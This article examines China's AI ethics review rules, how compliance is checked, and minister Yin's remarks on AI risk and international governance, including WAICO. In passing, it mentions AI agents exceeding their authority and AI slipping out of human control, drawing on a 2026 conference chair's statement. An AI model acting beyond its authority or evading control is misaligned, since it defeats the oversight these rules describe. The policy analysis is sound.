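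The rules do not require every institution developing AI to have a committee, although Geopolitechs writes that they do. They refer back to the 2023 requirement, which leaves "sensitive" areas undefined, and they provide for institutions that have no committee.

MOST promised in 2023 to adjust the re-review list as needed, which would be a good way to deal with vague categories. But the three AI items in the 2026 list match those of 2023 almost word for word, although AI advanced considerably in between. It remains unclear, for example, whether a companion chatbot that people become attached to counts as a system merging humans and machines. When the industry ministry launched a trial of AI ethics review in several provinces in May 2026, Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) named emotional dependence as one of the risks that prompted it.

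The 2026 rules also widen the exemption from expert re-review. A project can now skip it if registration or filing under the rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media or generative AI already makes ethics a condition. The industry ministry says this reduces the burden on companies, and examining the same questions twice would waste time. But many systems listed for re-review because they can influence public opinion must also go through filing. The internet regulator could therefore replace the independent ethics panel for some of the most widely used AI products.

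MOST's role has also changed since 2023, when it alone published the re-review list and interpreted the rules. It still coordinates ethics supervision across all the sciences and runs the registration platform. The industry ministry now leads on AI ethics and on interpreting the AI rules, and the two ministries draw up the AI list together. Yin keeps a say in which AI research needs outside review, but he no longer has the final word within the government.

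Yin's own published remarks on the subject are brief. His August 2024 article in *People's Daily* has one clause on it, calling for stronger ethics governance, just before a call to punish academic misconduct. The Party's Central Committee had used the same phrase on ethics a month earlier. The industry ministry had already released its draft when Yin promised better AI laws and ethical guidelines in October 2025.

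### Does anyone check?

Outsiders can see very little of how companies comply. The authorities should be fairly well informed, because institutions must register their committees and listed projects and report on them every year. Under the 2026 rules, MOST also shares AI registrations with other departments. Neither set of rules requires anyone to publish the entries, the number of rejections or the outcome of re-reviews.

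Some secrecy can be justified, since an application can describe an unreleased product or contain medical data. The 2023 Measures require committees to publish their procedures while protecting trade secrets. But MOST could publish yearly totals of committee decisions without exposing anyone, and these would show whether committees ever reject an AI project.

The 2023 Measures prohibit faking an approval, starting research without one and going beyond its terms. They also cover committee members who help an applicant cheat. They set no fines and leave penalties to other laws. The institution investigates first, unless it is itself under suspicion. Its supervising body then investigates instead, or the provincial science department if it has no supervising body, as with many private companies. Public cases of anyone being penalised for skipping an AI ethics review are very hard to find. This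 may be because companies comply, officials settle cases quietly, or few people are looking.

The scholar Li Xia 李侠 (2026), in *只有公众“盲人摸象”式介入，才能形成AI治理闭环*, argues that ethics rules fail in practice because they leave out the public. Li compares the rules to traffic lights, which work because ordinary people follow them. The 2023 Measures do let anyone report a violation, and the 2026 rules require clear channels for doing so. But a patient in the invented hospital would struggle to report a missing re-review, because the rules give the patient no way to find out whether one took place.

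## What does Yin say about AI risk and international governance?

Yin says that AI must stay under human oversight and that countries should write the rules for it together. He has said little to international audiences about particular dangers. The policy behind his remarks is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which was announced six days before he became minister. Xi Jinping announced it on 18 October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for partners in China's overseas investment programme, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

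### What the Initiative asks for

The full text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a list of suggestions and binds nobody. Five of them matter most for what Yin and other officials have said since:

- Developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace.
- Countries should test AI according to its level of risk and manage each tier differently.
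- Every country should have the same right to build and use AI, however small or weak it is and whatever its political system.
- Nobody should form "exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, or disrupt its supply chain through monopolies and coercive measures.
- Governments should discuss an international institution for AI within the framework of the United Nations.

The first two deal with the technology and the other three with power between states. The text names no country, but the complaint about coercive measures fits American limits on chip exports. China also asks governments to build ethics review systems, and MOST's review rules had become public only ten days before Xi spoke.

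The Initiative doesn't define the risk levels or name a body to do the testing. China wants rules that are based on broad consensus and respect differences between national policies, so a government that dislikes a rule could opt out of it.

### "Human oversight" in 2024

Yin made his clearest remark on AI risk at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024. He said that opinions on AI may differ, but there is a consensus that the goal must be that "AI is always subject to human oversight", and that reaching it requires cooperation between nations. The quotation comes from Xinhua's *China spearheads collaborative, inclusive agenda for global AI governance* (2024).

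Oversight can mean less than control. In the invented hospital project, a manager who reads the machine's logs every evening has oversight, while a nurse who can stop the sedative has control. The official English text of the Initiative uses "control", while Yin's remark uses "oversight". But Xinhua published the remark in English, so "oversight" may be a translator's choice and is weak evidence of a softer policy. More importantly, Yin doesn't specify in the remark who should do the overseeing or with what powers.

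Other speakers in Shanghai were more specific. Premier Li Qiang spoke of new challenges in law, security, employment and ethics. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, listed data leaks, copyright infringement, disinformation and bias. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu attacked attempts to monopolise AI resources, dictate the rules and create exclusive alliances. Yin's remark was more conciliatory than Ma's, as one might expect from a minister whose international work is mostly scientific cooperation.

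### The UN statement and the chair in 2025

Yin's May 2025 *Written Statement at the Tenth Multi-stakeholder Forum On Science, Technology and Innovation* contains two sentences on AI. In them, he supported the UN's leadership in coordinating work on AI, called for equal emphasis on development and security, and mentioned a Chinese plan to help other countries build AI capacity. He named no specific AI risk. A long passage on safety would have been out of place at a forum on the UN's development goals, but he could have mentioned a danger to poorer countries in a sentence.

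In the same statement, Yin cited two Chinese initiatives on scientific cooperation, one launched with Brazil, South Africa and the African Union, as efforts to make the global environment for science "open, fair, equitable and non-discriminatory". He used the Chinese version of this phrase again in September 2026. "Non-discriminatory" is the important word because China complains that other countries deny it technology they sell to friendly countries.

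Two months later Yin had his most prominent role in AI diplomacy. He chaired the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, which China holds together with WAIC, according to WIPO's *Global Solidarity in the AI Era* (2025). Representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations discussed three themes:

- deepening cooperation on innovation
- promoting inclusive development to narrow the global AI divide
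- strengthening joint governance so that AI serves the common good

WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, records no remarks by Yin and credits Ma and the mayor of Shanghai with the opening remarks. Li Qiang made the main political announcement at the conference's opening ceremony, proposing a global organisation for AI cooperation. Yin's role as chair shows that the government trusted him to run the discussion, but it is not evidence that he set the agenda.

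### Where was Yin at WAIC 2026?

Yin has no visible role in the official accounts of WAIC 2026. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Xi delivered the keynote on 17 July and that Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary, presided over the opening ceremony. Ke Jixin, a vice minister of industry, was the government speaker on AI and industry at the main forum. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that Ke also promised to go ahead with the ministry's pilot of AI ethics review.

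Yin may well have attended the event. The foreign ministry's list of senior Chinese attendees ends with "among others", and People's Daily Online named only three of the nine central ministries that hosted the event with the city of Shanghai: the foreign ministry, the planning commission and the industry ministry. Ministers also get less coverage when a president is present, so Yin's absence from these reports doesn't have to mean that he has lost standing. His absence does, however, fit the March 2026 rules, which had already given the industry ministry the lead on ethics.

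Xi asked how people could "get along with thinking machines" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI. As in the Initiative, China asks other governments to take AI's dangers seriously but not to use security as a reason for withholding technology.

### The G20 and Pujiang speeches

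Yin was more visible six weeks later, at the G20 innovation ministers' meeting in the United States. He used almost the same words as Xi, who had told WAIC that the world had entered an unprecedented period of active AI innovation. Yin said that there were both opportunities and challenges and that countries urgently needed to respond together, according to the Chinese readout. He offered China's help with building AI capacity and closing the digital divide.

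The readout doesn't specify the challenges. It lists the meeting's topics as policies that support innovation, technology for prosperity, and the training of skilled workers. Ministers agreed on principles for innovation policy and on improving workers' AI skills. Yin also held talks with science ministers or their representatives from countries including Britain and Argentina. The readout mentions no separate talks with Michael Kratsios, the American chair, so the meeting is better evidence that the Chinese and American governments can discuss AI and growth at the same forum than that they are working together on AI's risks.

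Yin named some risks two weeks later, at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai. He called AI, quantum technology and biotechnology a "double-edged sword" and said the misuse of data and violations of privacy needed urgent solutions. He also said that global governance of science suffered from incomplete mechanisms, fragmented rules and uneven development. In his view, these problems obstruct the sharing of knowledge and could widen the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't.

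"Fragmented rules" is a diplomatic slogan, but it also describes a practical problem. Suppose a small Kenyan company has an app that recognises crop diseases, and three neighbouring countries each require a different safety test. A large foreign competitor can pay for all three tests, while the Kenyan company may have to settle for one market. If the countries accepted each other's results, the Kenyan company could sell in all three after passing one test.

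Yin made four proposals:

1. Governments, companies, universities and scientific societies should cooperate more. China would strengthen its joint science committees with other governments and make it easier for foreigners to enter, work and live there.
2. China would expand scientific work with Belt and Road countries through joint laboratories, technology transfer and special programmes in fields including AI.
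3. China would take part in large international projects, such as the ITER fusion reactor and the SKA radio telescope, and invite foreign scientists into those it leads. It would also open more of its national research programmes to them and build open-source communities.
4. Countries should jointly write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical norms for emerging technology. China would put forward its own proposals for international rules on AI and would help international scientific organisations to set up in China.

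Only the fourth is mainly about governance. The other three would increase scientific contact, which could help indirectly because scientists who work together are more likely to hear about each other's accidents. But Yin didn't propose that governments report AI accidents to each other, test one another's models or agree on a limit that no developer may cross. He wants shared rules, but in the published excerpt of his speech he doesn't say what they should forbid.

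### The dangers Yin leaves out

Two other Chinese texts from the same summer cover far more than Yin's remarks do. One is the chair's statement from WAIC 2026, the host's summary of the conference's conclusions. The other is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, in a magazine of the internet regulator. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reported on the article on 16 September, a day after Yin's Pujiang speech appeared in print. The table compares both texts with Yin's remarks at WAIC, the UN, the G20 and Pujiang.

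| Danger | Yin, 2024–2026 | Chair's statement, July 2026 | Chen Yixin, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of data, loss of privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly as spying and leaks abroad |
| Wider gap between countries | Yes | Yes | Only as a call for balanced development |
| Loss of human control | Implied in 2024 | Yes | No |
| Cyberattacks and threats to infrastructure | No | Yes | Yes |
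| AI agents exceeding their authority | No | Yes | No |
| Damage to employment | No | Yes | No |
| Use by terrorists or organised crime | No | Yes | No, but he warns of "malicious actors" |
| Political rumours and propaganda | No | No | Yes |
| AI in warfare | No | No | Yes |

The chair's statement is the most specific of the three on advanced AI. It warns that frontier models, the most capable ones, could threaten finance, electricity, communications and transport, and says leading companies should therefore develop them cautiously, fit them with guardrails and deploy them safely. It also calls for clear limits on what agents may decide, records of what they did, and warnings when something is risky. For example, a company whose agent pays invoices might cap the payments the agent can make on its own and keep a log for auditors.

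Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said in state broadcaster CCTV News' *2026世界人工智能大会推动AI全球治理从倡议驶向行动* (2026) that openness had been a constant in China's position, but that this year the attention to preventing risks stood out, including the plan for emergency response systems.

Chen's worries are about national security. He wrote that hostile forces use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, that AI makes it easier to find weaknesses in computer systems, and that Chinese users leak sensitive data by entering it into foreign AI products. He wants closer coordination between departments, stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and specific laws covering AI from research to use.

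Part of the contrast comes from the three audiences. Yin was inviting foreign scientists to work with China, whereas Chen was writing for officials whose job is to stop attacks. Cybersecurity and propaganda are also outside MOST's remit. The contrast therefore doesn't show that Yin isn't worried about them.

His ministry's remit doesn't explain his silence on agents and frontier models as easily, because they come out of the research it plans. MOST's list of high-risk research has included highly autonomous decision systems since 2023. Yin could have told the Pujiang audience how China reviews such projects and asked how other countries do it. That would have been a more useful start on common rules than a general warning that technology is a double-edged sword.

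### A new organisation in Shanghai

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) grew out of Li Qiang's 2025 proposal. Xinhua reported that Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed its founding agreement for China on 16 July 2026 and that 29 countries became founding members, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia. WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops beneficially, safely and fairly.

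The agreement covers the organisation's functions, structure, membership and decision-making. After the signing, China and the other founders still had to get WAICO running. Xinhua described three priorities: helping developing countries build AI capacity, matching countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's role.

WAICO is outside the UN, although the Initiative had called for discussing an AI institution within the UN framework. China responds that WAICO follows the UN Charter and will explore ways to work with the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests the UN doesn't treat WAICO as a hostile rival. The chair's statement also supports the UN's own dialogue on AI governance and its international scientific panel on AI.

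Yin mentioned WAICO at Pujiang right after complaining about fragmented rules. Whether WAICO reduces that fragmentation depends on who joins. Its founders come from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, so the United States is not among them. If the United States, which has the strongest models, stays out, WAICO could align its members' rules without narrowing the largest split.

### Who wrote the international ethics plan?

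On 17 July, the day after the signing, China released an International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan at WAIC. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) attributes it to the joint guidance of the industry ministry and "relevant parties". MOST may be one of those parties, but neither the English nor the Chinese report names it, so crediting the plan to Yin would be a guess.

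The plan invites countries to govern ethics throughout an AI system's life, sort risks by type and level, adapt rules quickly and involve the whole supply chain. It calls for action suited to each country's conditions and builds on the UN's Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. The industry ministry will work with international organisations on the next steps, which include training for developing countries, clearer responsibilities for companies, and open-source tools that explain an AI system's decisions, protect privacy or correct bias.

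### Help for poorer countries or a bid for influence?

Supporters see China's offer chiefly as practical help. At WAIC, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, AI application centres with six regional and multilateral groups, and a weather warning system, MAZU, for use in 30 countries. Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton said the plans showed a long-term commitment to making AI benefit the world. Armin Grunwald, head of the German parliament's technology assessment office, praised the idea of AI as a global public good. A Rwandan university dean said open-source models make advanced technology easier to obtain for countries with few resources. Xinhua collected all three comments for a feature on foreign approval of China's proposals, so they don't show how common such views are.

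The dean's argument is the strongest of these because anyone can check it. A university in Kigali can download a Chinese model today, adapt it to a local language and keep using it even if relations with Beijing worsen. The training places are a much smaller contribution, since a thousand a year across about 130 developing countries is seven or eight people per country.

Critics see WAICO as a bid for influence. China proposed it, hosts it, and would supply much of the technology and training that its members want. Officials who learn on Chinese systems may later buy them and prefer Chinese standards. Other powers also seek influence through aid and training, and recipients can still benefit, but they do risk becoming dependent. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai also warn against a new technological dependence. They argue that cooperation must go beyond buying equipment, connecting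 to platforms and short training courses, and that it should leave countries with their own computing infrastructure, skilled people and tools for assessing safety.

The other criticism is that China's proposals impose few binding duties. China partly concedes this in its reply to the charge that it is seeking influence. According to Xinhua's account of the agreement, WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation, and joining it won't affect a country's work with others or put "unnecessary" constraints on its AI development. Members are to be equal, and any country may join. Chinese officials also say that the other side is the one with exclusive groups, as Ma argued in 2024.

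The reassurance makes WAICO easier to join, but it also makes the organization harder to use against a dangerous AI system. If a leading company in a member country planned to release a model that could help attack power grids, the other members could discuss it and share advice, but nothing China has announced would let them inspect the model or delay its release. China has some influence over other countries through what it supplies, but it has not yet proposed an arrangement that would give them a comparable say over AI developed in China.
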